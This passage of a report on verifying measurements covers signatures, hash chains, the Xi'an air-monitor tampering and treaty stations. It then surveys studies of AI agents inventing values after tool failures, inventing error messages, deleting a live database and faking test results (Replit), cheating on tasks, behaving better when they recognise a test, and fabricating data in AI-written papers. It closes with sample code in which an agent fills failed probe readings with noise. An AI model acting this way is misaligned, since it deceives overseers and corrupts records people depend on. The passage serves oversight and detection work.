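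Step 2 is the weak point because the thermometer's software could skip the measurement and sign a stored value, which in a steady cold store would usually be right. The IETF's standard makes the signer responsible for ensuring that values are still fresh. It also suggests that the device report the delay between measuring and signing. The verifier then adds that delay to the time since it sent the nonce. If the reply takes 3 seconds and the thermometer reports a delay of 20 minutes, the reading is at most 20 minutes and 3 seconds old. This works only if the overseer trusts the reported delay. A physical watermark doesn't rely on such a report, because the temperature itself has to respond.

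### Chained records

Signed readings still have to survive in an archive, perhaps for years. A hash chain makes it hard to rewrite the archive later. Each entry has a link, which the logger calculates from the entry and the link before it:

link(k) = hash(link(k−1), entry(k))

Changing, removing or inserting an entry changes its link and every later one. But someone who controls the whole file can recalculate all the links and leave no visible fault. The overseer therefore needs a copy of a recent link that the operator can't alter. If the logger sends its latest link to the overseer every midnight, an operator who forgot Tuesday's readings can't insert them on Friday, because the new chain wouldn't produce the link the overseer received on Tuesday night.

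The chain protects the newest entries less well. An operator can delete everything since midnight and claim that the logger was off. Sending links more often shortens the period that can be deleted this way, and the counters show how many readings are missing once the logger is running again.

Together, a nonce and a chain also set the earliest and latest times an entry could have been made. An entry that contains a nonce can't be older than the nonce, and an entry covered by a link must have existed before the overseer received that link. If the overseer sends a nonce at noon and receives the link at midnight, the thermometer signed the entry in those 12 hours, even if its clock is wrong.

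At Sellafield, anyone could open and change the pellet spreadsheets. A hash chain would have exposed later changes, but it would not have stopped workers from typing in old diameters as they went along, so it would have preserved data that was false from the start.

### Cotton in the air monitors of Xi'an

In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an falsified air pollution readings without changing any data. The monitoring station in the city's Chang'an district sent its measurements every hour to a national centre in Beijing, which published them live. When the station moved to a university roof in February, Li Sen, head of the district's air monitoring unit, got hold of its key and memorised the password to its monitors, according to InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104*, a case summary in a United Nations database of environmental law.

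Li and several subordinates then stuffed cotton into the samplers that draw in outside air. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports 28 tamperings in February and early March. Li told the court that the director of the district's environmental bureau had ordered them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings".

The instruments correctly measured air that the cotton had filtered. If the station had signed each reading with a secure key and a new nonce, the readings would have passed every check. A hash chain would have shown only that nobody had altered the misleading readings afterwards.

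Officials in Beijing noticed that the readings were too low, and the court compared them with readings from nearby stations. Between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, the station's reading for PM10, a measure of airborne particles, fell from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, the station's reading jumped from 188 to 426 in an hour, while the others barely changed. A second station, in Yanliang district, reported about 15 micrograms of finer particles per cubic metre when other sites in the district had more than four times as much. The official in charge there had moved the samplers out of view of the security cameras before putting the cotton in them.

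The court sentenced the five Chang'an defendants to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer system. It reasoned that the samplers were part of the system and that blocking them with cotton distorted its data. It also found that the cotton affected the airflow, so a signed record of the flow through each sampler might have revealed the blockage.

In a cold store, a bag of ice beside the thermometer would have the same effect as the cotton. A second thermometer elsewhere in the room would reveal the tampering once the store warmed up, but on a normal day both would show about 4 degrees. The treaty seismometer has an unusual advantage because disturbing its surroundings produces the kind of signal it measures. Ice placed beside a thermometer is detectable only if it changes the reading, and it may be there to keep the reading from changing.

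### Stolen keys and altered software

Anyone who obtains a device's private key can sign any reading without having the device, so the IETF's standard also considers how keys are protected during manufacturing. If the manufacturer creates the key on a computer and copies it into the device, it has to protect that computer and the path between them, along with any keys used for that protection. If the device creates its own key, as the treaty seismometer would have done, the private key never has to leave the device. Someone must still make sure that the public key on file came from that device and not from an attacker.

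Protection inside the device varies widely. A phone can keep keys in a part of the processor that ordinary apps can't reach. Specialised chips also resist attackers who open them, disturb their power supply or measure their radio emissions. In a very simple device, such as a Bluetooth speaker, the only barrier may be its sturdy case, according to the IETF's standard. Many cheap temperature loggers probably have protection closer to the speaker's than to the phone's.

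The overseer can sometimes detect a stolen key. If the real thermometer and a copy both report to the overseer, two different messages will eventually have the same counter. A thief can avoid this by cutting off the real thermometer, but still can't change older records covered by links the overseer received before the theft without breaking the chain.

Altered software can send the signing chip a false temperature, and the chip will sign it, so an attacker doesn't need to steal the key. In remote attestation, a separate, protected part of the device hashes the software and signs the hash. The verifier then compares that hash with the hash of the approved version. This detects altered software as long as an attacker can't alter the part that does the hashing. It doesn't detect a mistake in the approved version, such as a bug that repeats the last temperature when the sensor stops responding.

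Where the signing takes place in the chain of equipment also matters. Stuxnet intercepted data between the sensors and the controller's normal program, so that program would have signed the replayed values. Signing in the sensor would have exposed them. Even then, an attacker who reached the wire between the sensing element and the chip that turns its voltage into numbers could feed in a false voltage.

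### Treaty stations and new standards in 2025 and 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. CTBTO (2025) reports that 301 of the 321 planned stations were in place by 30 June 2025 and that 292 had met its specifications. The network includes seismic stations and stations that detect radioactive particles. In the 1996 Sandia report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations because many countries have to be able to check the data. According to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System*, each station now digitally signs its data, and its equipment enclosures have tamper detectors.

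CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* describes a three-day course in April 2026 for the station staff who manage these keys. The course covered how to generate key pairs and how to request and install certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular station. Several of the equipment models covered were digitizers, which turn a seismometer's voltage into numbers, so data can be signed very close to the sensor.

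Other seismic networks may have less protection. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reports that a Greek team could interrupt and falsify data from networked seismic sensors. The article contrasts these sensors with the test-ban network, which uses encrypted links.

The IETF is still working out how to add freshness to everyday protocols. Its May 2026 draft, *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert*, adds nonces to the certificate request process so that a device can't use an old statement about its software to get a new certificate. The working group's list, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, also includes a 2024 proposal for "epoch markers", which develops the idea of epoch identifiers.

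### The price of a signature

The Singapore researchers preferred noise fingerprints partly because industrial devices have little computing power. This was a serious objection to signatures when Omura wrote in 1990. A smart-card chip that was new at the time took about two seconds to do the main calculation in a signature, even with keys much shorter than today's. That delay would still be acceptable for a thermometer that reports once an hour.

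A method that takes less computation is the HMAC, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. Mukhortova and Afonin found it faster than a common signature scheme in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, a 2025 conference poster about the tablets that test-ban inspectors would carry. They recommend HMACs for large volumes of routine data and signatures for critical evidence. An HMAC is fine for an overseer who trusts everyone who holds the key, but it would have failed in Simmons's problem because a host that could check the code could also forge it.

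For continuous data, the size of the signature can matter more than the computing time. Sandia's seismometer would have produced about 100 million bits a day, or 11,600 bits every ten seconds. Adding a common 64-byte signature to each ten-second block would increase the data by about 4%. ML-DSA, a newer American standard designed to resist quantum computers, has signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, which would more than double the data. Signing five-minute blocks instead would reduce the increase to about 6%, but the monitor would have to wait up to five minutes to check a reading.

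A sensor buried in concrete may also outlast the security of its signature scheme. The mathematician John Pollard broke one of the two schemes that Simmons analysed in the 1985 paper within a week of the scheme's presentation. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that many devices use today, so owners of long-lived sensors should plan to move to post-quantum schemes such as ML-DSA.

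Replacing a signature scheme usually means sending the sensor new software, which the sensor verifies by checking a signature. If that signature uses the old scheme and someone breaks the scheme before the update arrives, the sensor can't tell a genuine update from a forged one. A manufacturer can avoid this by installing a second way to verify updates at the factory, such as a post-quantum public key or a shared HMAC key. Mukhortova and Afonin list HMACs as resistant to quantum computers, but anyone who held the shared key could install any software on the sensor.

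## AI agents that report a value when the tool returned none

A signature protects a reading only until a program copies the value into a report. That program may now be an AI agent, a language model that can run tools such as database queries, web requests and scripts. Someone who asks an agent for a tank's temperature usually sees the agent's answer but not the tool's output. If the tool returned nothing usable, the agent may still give a number.

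Tools can fail in two ways. A signalled failure comes with an error message, such as "permission denied". In an unsignalled failure, the tool reports success but returns no usable value. Its output might be an empty field, half of a table or a reading from last week.

### Faults that lead to false answers

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke tools to see what four agents would report. The agents (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) worked on 30 tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server. In each run, the researchers made one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Some faults, such as a locked database, cleared up on half of the retries, while others never did. Every task had another way to get the answer.

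In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents answered correctly in 45.6%. In 37.1% of runs they failed honestly, which includes giving no result. In the remaining 17.3% they stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, which the researchers call fabrication. That label covers any wrong value, so it probably includes some ordinary mistakes.

Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers against the known results. Two other models graded a sample of 216 runs the same way and agreed on 94% of them, but on only 67% when sorting the runs by behaviour, such as repeating a failed call or drifting from the task.

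| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script ends with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
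| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data caused by far the most fabrication. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for all rows. The real total was $48,750.

The 38.3% fabrication rate may understate the danger of partial data, because it covers all 324 runs in which the researchers planned this fault. In 17 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the output had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

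The fabrication rate also varied by agent. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly as many correct answers as DeepSeek but fabricated in 19.0% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues emphasise the type of fault over the model because fault type explains 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, while the model explains 3.8%. Most of the variation between runs therefore has other causes.

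### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found a pattern they call silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them and builds its answer on them, without first trying other options. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

The researchers also counted how often agents repeated a call that had visibly failed. Agents that repeated it three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. Part of this difference comes from the grouping, because partial and malformed data don't produce a visible failure, so nearly all runs with such data fall into the group with few repeats. Without those runs, the 20.7% would drop to roughly 14%, a figure calculated from the published percentages.

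A separate experiment gives better evidence because the researchers changed only what the tool returned and kept the task, the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, about 20% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a message that the data were unavailable. For DeepSeek, the rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 37% to 33%, so a clear error message does not help every model much.

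Written reasoning gave the agents a chance to notice that data were incomplete. When the researchers removed the reasoning step, the overall fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and the rate for partial data rose from 38% to 52%. Telling the agents never to invent a value reduced the overall rate to 13.7% but left the rate for partial data at about 40%, since an agent that hasn't noticed a problem has no reason to apply the instruction.

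### Failures with and without an error message

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) used 1,024 questions that each asked for one value from a fictional internal system, such as an account balance, a sensor reading or a flight's status. The model had to call a tool to get the value, but every call returned the same unusable output, even when the model retried. Because the model had no way to find the right answer, its only honest response was to report that the tool had failed.

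Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash with a short instruction to base its answer on the value the tool returned. A larger model from the same family compared each response with the tool's output. It counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value the output did not support, or blamed an invented policy or limitation for the missing value. The researchers left out 336 questions that asked for something the tool was not designed to provide, because refusing those could be honest. On the other 688, 14.10% of responses were dishonest.

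| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses, no instruction about tool output | Dishonest responses, told to use the tool's value |
|---|---|---|
| Success, value redacted | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Success, value corrupted | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Success, stale data | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Success, needed field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Success, empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Success, output cut off | 8.1% | 3.5% |
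| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

With the instruction, none of the 172 responses to a signalled failure was dishonest, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The 14.10% average depends on the researchers making all eight failure types equally common. For the six unsignalled types alone, the average was 18.8%.

The highest figure should be interpreted carefully because Sethi and colleagues count a response as fabricated if it passes on unusable content as the answer, such as "the balance is [REDACTED]". A reader would notice that, and software expecting a number would reject it. Stale data are more dangerous for measurements because an old temperature looks exactly like a new one. The stale-data category also includes outputs that held no value, so the 18.6% does not measure only the copying of old numbers.

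The two studies' results conflict on signalled failures. Kaynar's agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs after "permission denied" and 14.7% after a timeout. One likely reason is that they had several tools and other data, so they could assemble a plausible answer from what was left. The models and the grading also differed. An agent that monitors a steady signal is closer to Kaynar's agents, because it often has earlier readings to draw on even when the latest call returns a clear error.

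### A required status line

Sethi and colleagues found a simple remedy for the unsignalled failures. They required the model to begin each answer with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, and told it to choose FAILED if the tool returned an error, an empty result, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text or data of the wrong shape.

An instruction that gave the model a named way to declare failure reduced dishonest responses from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to six (0.87%). Responses improved on 92 questions and got worse on one. Two other instructions told the model to check the output but gave it no such option, and 4.51% and 6.54% of responses remained dishonest. The researchers conclude that models need an explicit alternative to answering.

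The status line also helped with instructions written by other developers. Sethi and colleagues examined nine widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none of their standard instructions covered what to do when a tool fails. With CrewAI's instructions, the status line cut dishonest responses from 28.29% to 6.09% on questions the researchers had set aside. It cut them from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's instructions and from 12.06% to 5.81% with those of smolagents.

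An overseer's software can read the line. When the model declared FAILED, the rest of its response was honest more than 99.6% of the time. It fabricated almost half the time when it left the line out, so the software should treat a missing line as a failure.

The experiment could not measure false alarms because every tool output was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly, but it would be useless for monitoring. Anyone adopting the status line should also test it with working tools and count how often the model rejects good readings.

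The grading is another weak point, because the researchers checked the judge against only 30 responses, which one person had labelled. They also acknowledge that models tend to favour outputs resembling their own. But this bias would have to differ greatly between the two sets of instructions to explain a fall from 97 dishonest responses to six.

### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues did not rely on the agent to declare a failure. They used a second, more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor it. Once an error appeared, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent up to five pieces of advice, such as to stop repeating a call that would never succeed. When the agent submitted its final answer, a series of checks looked for signs of fabrication:

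1. For a question about a total, average or count, ordinary code recalculated the result from the rows the agent had retrieved and rejected an answer that didn't match.
2. For other answers, code extracted the main values and searched for them in all the tool outputs. It rejected the answer if none of them appeared anywhere. This is a grounding check.
3. If the answer contained no value to check, the code asked the agent to restate its result.
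4. The monitor then checked whether the answer addressed a different question from the one in the task.

The agent could revise a rejected answer once. The researchers first asked a language model whether an answer looked fabricated, but it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. A check written in code works better because it can compare the numbers directly.

With the complete system, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth check, fabrication was 13.4%. These figures also reflect the monitor's advice during the run, so they don't measure the effect of the grounding check alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers was also 5.7 percentage points lower.

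The system reduced fabrication least when the tool returned partial data, the most common cause. The fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and it was 40.7% without the fourth check. The monitor never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs, because it responded only to errors and partial data don't produce them. The final checks didn't help much either, because a sum calculated from half a table matches the half that the tool returned.

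### A tank that stays at 60 degrees

Neither study tested steady signals, so applying their results to such signals requires inference. Suppose a thermostat keeps a hot-water tank at 60 degrees, and an agent reports the tank's temperature every hour to the nearest half degree. The tool that reads the temperature fails after 01:00, and the heater fails after 03:00.

| Time | True temperature | Tool's output | Agent's report | Compared with the true temperature | Does 60.0 appear in the tool outputs? | Did the tool return a reading from the last 30 minutes? |
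|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | 60.0 | 60.0, measured at 01:00 | 60.0 | Correct | Yes | Yes |
| 02:00 | 60.0 | Success, but no value | 60.0 | Correct | Yes | No |
| 03:00 | 60.0 | 60.0, measured at 01:00 | 60.0 | Correct | Yes | No |
| 04:00 | 52.0 | 60.0, measured at 01:00 | 60.0 | Wrong | Yes | No |

The last three reports are fabricated because no measurement at those times produced them. Grading against the true temperature, as Kaynar and colleagues did for their tasks, catches only the 04:00 report. The grounding check catches none because 60.0 appears in the 01:00 output, but checking the time of the measurement catches all three.

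The first of these problems also distorts estimates of how often an agent fabricates. If the agent repeats an old value in a fraction f of tool failures, and that value is still right with probability p, then grading against the truth gives an apparent fabrication rate of

f × (1 − p).

If f is 18.6%, the rate that Sethi and colleagues found for stale data, and p is 95%, the apparent rate is 0.9%. A test with 100 tool failures would contain about 19 fabricated readings but have a 39% chance of finding no wrong answers. Sethi and colleagues avoid this problem by having a judge compare the answer with the tool's output, so a lucky guess still counts as fabrication.

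Recalculation has a similar weakness. Suppose the tank is at 60 degrees for 20 hours and at 52 degrees for the last four, but the tool returns only the first 12 hourly readings. The agent reports a daily average of 60.0, and code that uses the same 12 rows also gets 60.0. The true average is 58.7, and the agent has missed the cold period. Counting the rows would show that half the day is missing.

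A grounding check can also pass numbers that the agent invented. Suppose the tool reports tenths of a degree, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 degrees, and a day's log holds 24 genuine readings. Those readings cover nearly all the values the thermometer is likely to give. If the agent draws a made-up reading from a distribution with the right average and spread, there is about a 96% chance that it matches one of the 24. Kaynar's check is even weaker on longer answers, because it rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in the outputs, so nine invented temperatures would pass alongside one real one.

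A stricter check would match each reported value to a specific tool call, then confirm that the call went to the right sensor, that the reading is recent and that no rows are missing. The overseer needs a log of tool calls that the agent can't edit. The check also depends on accurate timestamps. If the tool puts the current time on a stored value, the overseer needs another way to confirm that the reading is new, such as a nonce.

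The status line would probably catch the missing value at 02:00, but it is less certain to catch the old reading at 03:00 because the instruction's list of unusable outputs doesn't mention outdated data. An overseer could add a maximum age to the list, but the agent can apply it only if the tool's output includes the measurement time.

Software between the tool and the agent could apply the same rule and turn a stale, empty or incomplete output into an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues suggest this as future work. Their results suggest that it would nearly eliminate fabrication in simple lookups. Kaynar's results suggest that some fabrication would remain in longer tasks.

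Having ordinary software log the readings is safer than letting the agent write them. The software can copy the temperature from the tool's output into the log and leave a gap when there isn't one. The agent can still comment on the readings but can't add any. After the Sellafield falsifications, the inspectorate similarly told BNFL to send readings directly from the laser to the computer.

### Invented error messages

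Agents can also make the opposite mistake and report a failure that did not happen. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a test of a banking agent based on GPT-4o that led the three JPMorgan researchers to study this behavior. A user threatened that the agent's connection would "die" if it did not provide some information. The agent replied with three realistic software error messages, with memory addresses, then resumed normal service when the user changed approach. According to the researchers, none of these errors had occurred.

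In controlled tests, researchers gave GPT-4o the role of a bank employee who must help customers but may not show them their bills. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers gradually added rules against honest responses, such as admitting to being an AI or citing a policy. The agent fabricated nothing in 360 turns under the mildest rules. After the researchers removed the billing data and barred the agent from stepping out of its role, it blamed a slow "hand-off" between two computer systems that its instructions never mentioned.

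Under the stricter rules, such excuses appeared in six of eight 60-turn conversations. In those six, between one and 30 turns contained fabricated excuses. Rodríguez and colleagues report 3.8 times as many at the strictest level tested as at the milder one, but they excluded a conversation with no excuses from one average and included one in the other. Treating both levels the same way gives a ratio of about five.

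Part of the fabrication came from the agent's instructions. At the strictest level, they included a screen with a cut-off error message, which the agent completed, adding a 30-second timeout. The instructions at lower levels had already permitted plausible explanations and hinted at this sort of excuse. The tests therefore show that GPT-4o will fabricate when its instructions leave it almost no alternative, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

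The researchers also tried giving the agent the correct billing data partway through a conversation. The agent used the data if it had not yet fabricated anything, but ignored it in the four trials where it had already fabricated something in at least two turns. Each condition had only one trial, so this apparent threshold might not replicate.

When an agent invents a timeout, the gap it leaves in the temperature record looks like an equipment fault. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's claims with the system's records, although they have not tested this. The comparison is simple for a tank. If the agent reports a timeout at 04:00 but the tool's log shows a reading of 52.0 degrees, the report is false.

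### Fabrication in real use

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin said that Replit's AI coding agent had deleted a live database and generated 4,000 fictional users. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) also reports his claims that the agent used fake data to hide faults, fabricated reports and gave false results for software tests. Lemkin had told it 11 times in capital letters not to change the code.

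The details come from Lemkin's own account. He also said the agent "admitted it lied on purpose", but a language model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, called the mistakes unacceptable and promised an investigation. He said Replit had begun to separate its customers' test databases from their live ones. This protects live data from deletion, but it doesn't stop an agent from inventing test results.

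Agents misreport less often in ordinary use than in experiments that break tools on purpose. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it could not convert. The agent mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, but an overseer who read only the final report would have missed it.

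### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are no longer the newest. Kaynar and colleagues included two from the Llama 3.1 series, and the JPMorgan tests used only GPT-4o. Sethi and colleagues relied mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with smaller tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open models from OpenAI. In all three smaller tests, the instruction to use the tool's value increased fabrication by between 6 and 17 percentage points. Current agents may have quite different error rates, but even a better model cannot recognise an old reading if nothing in the tool's output shows when it was taken.

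The AI safety company Gray Swan tracks a related problem in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

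Cheating in this test means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was using. The test does not measure how often an agent reports a reading that its tool never returned, so a low score is only indirect evidence about fabricated measurements. The estimates are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

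Models may also cheat less when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task to tell models that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single task designed to tempt models to cheat.

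On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs. peralice at first took some of these cases for grading errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. Inspecting or re-running the code could reveal this mismatch, which was not detectable from the descriptions alone.

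## Checking a measurement pipeline that an AI agent built

An AI agent can also write the program that collects, cleans and reports readings, then leave it running for months. If the program makes up a value whenever a sensor fails to return a reading, the invented numbers will not appear in any conversation with the agent. The overseer therefore has to examine the code, the data going into it and how the program responds to changes.

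Passing its own tests is weak evidence that a pipeline built by an AI agent works. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 attempts by agents to repair code in security datasets. It confirmed 170 silent failures, in which the code could pass its tests and still be unsafe.

### Checking AI-written papers against their code

Research papers by AI systems are a useful place to look for invented values, because many come with the code behind their results. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, had a coding agent check 144 such papers. Their system, FabScore, works in four stages:

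1. It extracts the numerical results from the paper's tables and results section, along with its figures, and treats each as a separate claim.
2. It reads the code, data files and logs, and settles any claims that these already confirm or contradict.
3. It runs the code to test the remaining claims.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
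| Verified | The code, logs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The program used different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The program followed a different procedure from the one in the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The program produced a different number from the one in the paper | 3.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence (two verdicts) | The checker could not decide | 28.8% |

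The three types of fabrication make up 21.2% of claims, or about 30% of those that FabScore could classify. But Chen and colleagues count any mismatch between paper and code as fabrication, including honest mistakes. About a quarter of the experiment fabrications were formulas that the program calculated incorrectly.

A smaller group of about 590 claims, or 8% of the total, involves values that no experiment produced. It consists of the 45% of experiment fabrications in which a fixed or simulated number replaced part of the experiment, and the 65% of data fabrications in which made-up data replaced real data.

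One conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, give or take 4.5. According to the paper, this was the share of trials that reached a goal within a time limit. The program actually added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. A reader without the code would have seen a believable average and spread.

Fabrication rates ranged from 53.6% of claims in the worst of the five groups of papers to 0.4% for FARS, the newest system. The overall rate therefore reflects this mix of papers and is a poor guide to current systems. The rate for papers accepted by a 2025 conference for AI authors is also hard to interpret, because FabScore could not decide 68.5% of their claims. The true number of fabrications there could be much higher than the number it found.

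When FabScore does report a fabrication, it is usually right. Human experts reviewed its findings in 30 papers and confirmed 142 of 144 from the version using Anthropic's Claude Code, a precision of 98.6%. With OpenAI's Codex as the checker, the experts confirmed 270 of 337, or 80.1%.

Chen and colleagues preferred the Claude Code version of FabScore because it made fewer false accusations. They did not measure how many fabrications it missed, but their comparison suggests it missed many, so a clean result from FabScore is much weaker evidence than an accusation. The Codex version found 270 real fabrications in the same papers. If both versions split the papers into claims the same way, the Claude Code version found at most 53% of the total.

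Reviewing only the text works far worse. The conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about just 13.8% of the fabrications that FabScore found in the same papers. The reviewers mostly noticed contradictions within a paper and rarely compared the paper with its code.

### What logs reveal

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers about them. They gave the systems a new task, to learn a hidden rule for classifying strings of coloured shapes. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the correct answers in the test data, so a program that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%.

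The reversed answers are a planted change, a known alteration that an overseer makes to see whether the reported values change too. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. The researchers traced these scores to the system using only part of the data or making up its own.

The other system, Agent Laboratory, did the same in two of its 20 runs. In one it used part of the data and scored 71%, just above the 70% limit. In the other it made up a dataset and scored 66%, which looked normal, so the fabrication was visible only in the code and logs. The reason recorded in the logs was that made-up data would allow faster training or prototyping. Neither paper mentioned the substitution.

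Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find faults in these projects. They chose four faults, such as training a program on its own test data, and gave the model 200 projects for each fault. Half of the projects had the fault, and the researchers had inserted it in some of them.

| What the model received | Faulty projects detected | Sound projects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
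| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With only the paper, the model did little better than guessing. Adding logs and code helped a great deal, but the false alarm rate was still 30%, which is too high for routine monitoring. If one project in 20 had a fault, only about one alarm in eight would be correct. A model like this could help decide which projects a person should read first.

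The four faults did not include undisclosed made-up data, so the model might do better or worse at finding invented readings. Log review also works only if the logs are complete and the agent cannot edit them.

### Testing an agent on shuffled data

An overseer can also change the data and check that the agent's conclusion changes. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues at Berkeley and Microsoft Research developed this approach in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026). They gave 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, to GPT-5.2-Codex. One question was whether soccer players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

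For each question, the agent analysed the real data 100 times and a shuffled version 100 times. Shuffling each column separately kept its values but destroyed any relationship between columns. The researchers also made small changes that should not affect the answer, such as renaming columns or hinting at the answer they expected.

The first of their two checks asks whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The second measures how much the answers on real and shuffled data overlap:

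overlap = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

Here f and g are the distributions of answers on the real and shuffled data. An overlap of 0 means the agent's answers clearly distinguish real data from shuffled data, and 1 means they don't distinguish them at all. The researchers required an overlap below 0.2.

Five datasets passed both checks, and five failed both because the agent usually answered no. The remaining dataset, about Californian schools, passed the check on its average answer, which was 55.8, but failed the check on overlap, which was 0.28. A dataset about mortgages had a lower average, 53.5, but passed both checks because its overlap was only 0.10.

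A "yes" was therefore poorly supported for six of the 11 datasets, although a single run could produce one for any of them. Repeating the analysis would have revealed the problem in five of the six, and only the schools dataset needed the comparison with shuffled data.

In the shuffled runs, the agent also sometimes found a strong relationship where none existed, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion was did not help much, because its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual stability (0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data).

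The full procedure takes 200 runs per question. Most verdicts on the real data settled within five runs, but three unclear cases needed far more. Rewolinski and colleagues mainly used one agent, which may have seen the public datasets during training.

Shuffling would not help with a steady temperature, because a record that stays at 5 degrees looks almost the same after shuffling and has exactly the same average. The overseer needs to make a change that would alter the correct output.

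### A vaccine refrigerator at 5 degrees

The rest of this section uses as an example an imaginary refrigerator that stores vaccines at 5 degrees. The vaccines must stay between 2 and 8 degrees. A probe measures the temperature every five minutes, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and a program on a remote server records the readings.

The connection to the probe sometimes drops, which causes errors on the clinic's dashboard. A manager asks the AI agent that maintains the program to stop the errors, and it writes this:

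```python
def temperature():
    try:
        value = probe.read(timeout=5)
        state.last_good = value
    except ProbeError:
        value = state.last_good + random.gauss(0, 0.1)
    return round(value, 1)
```

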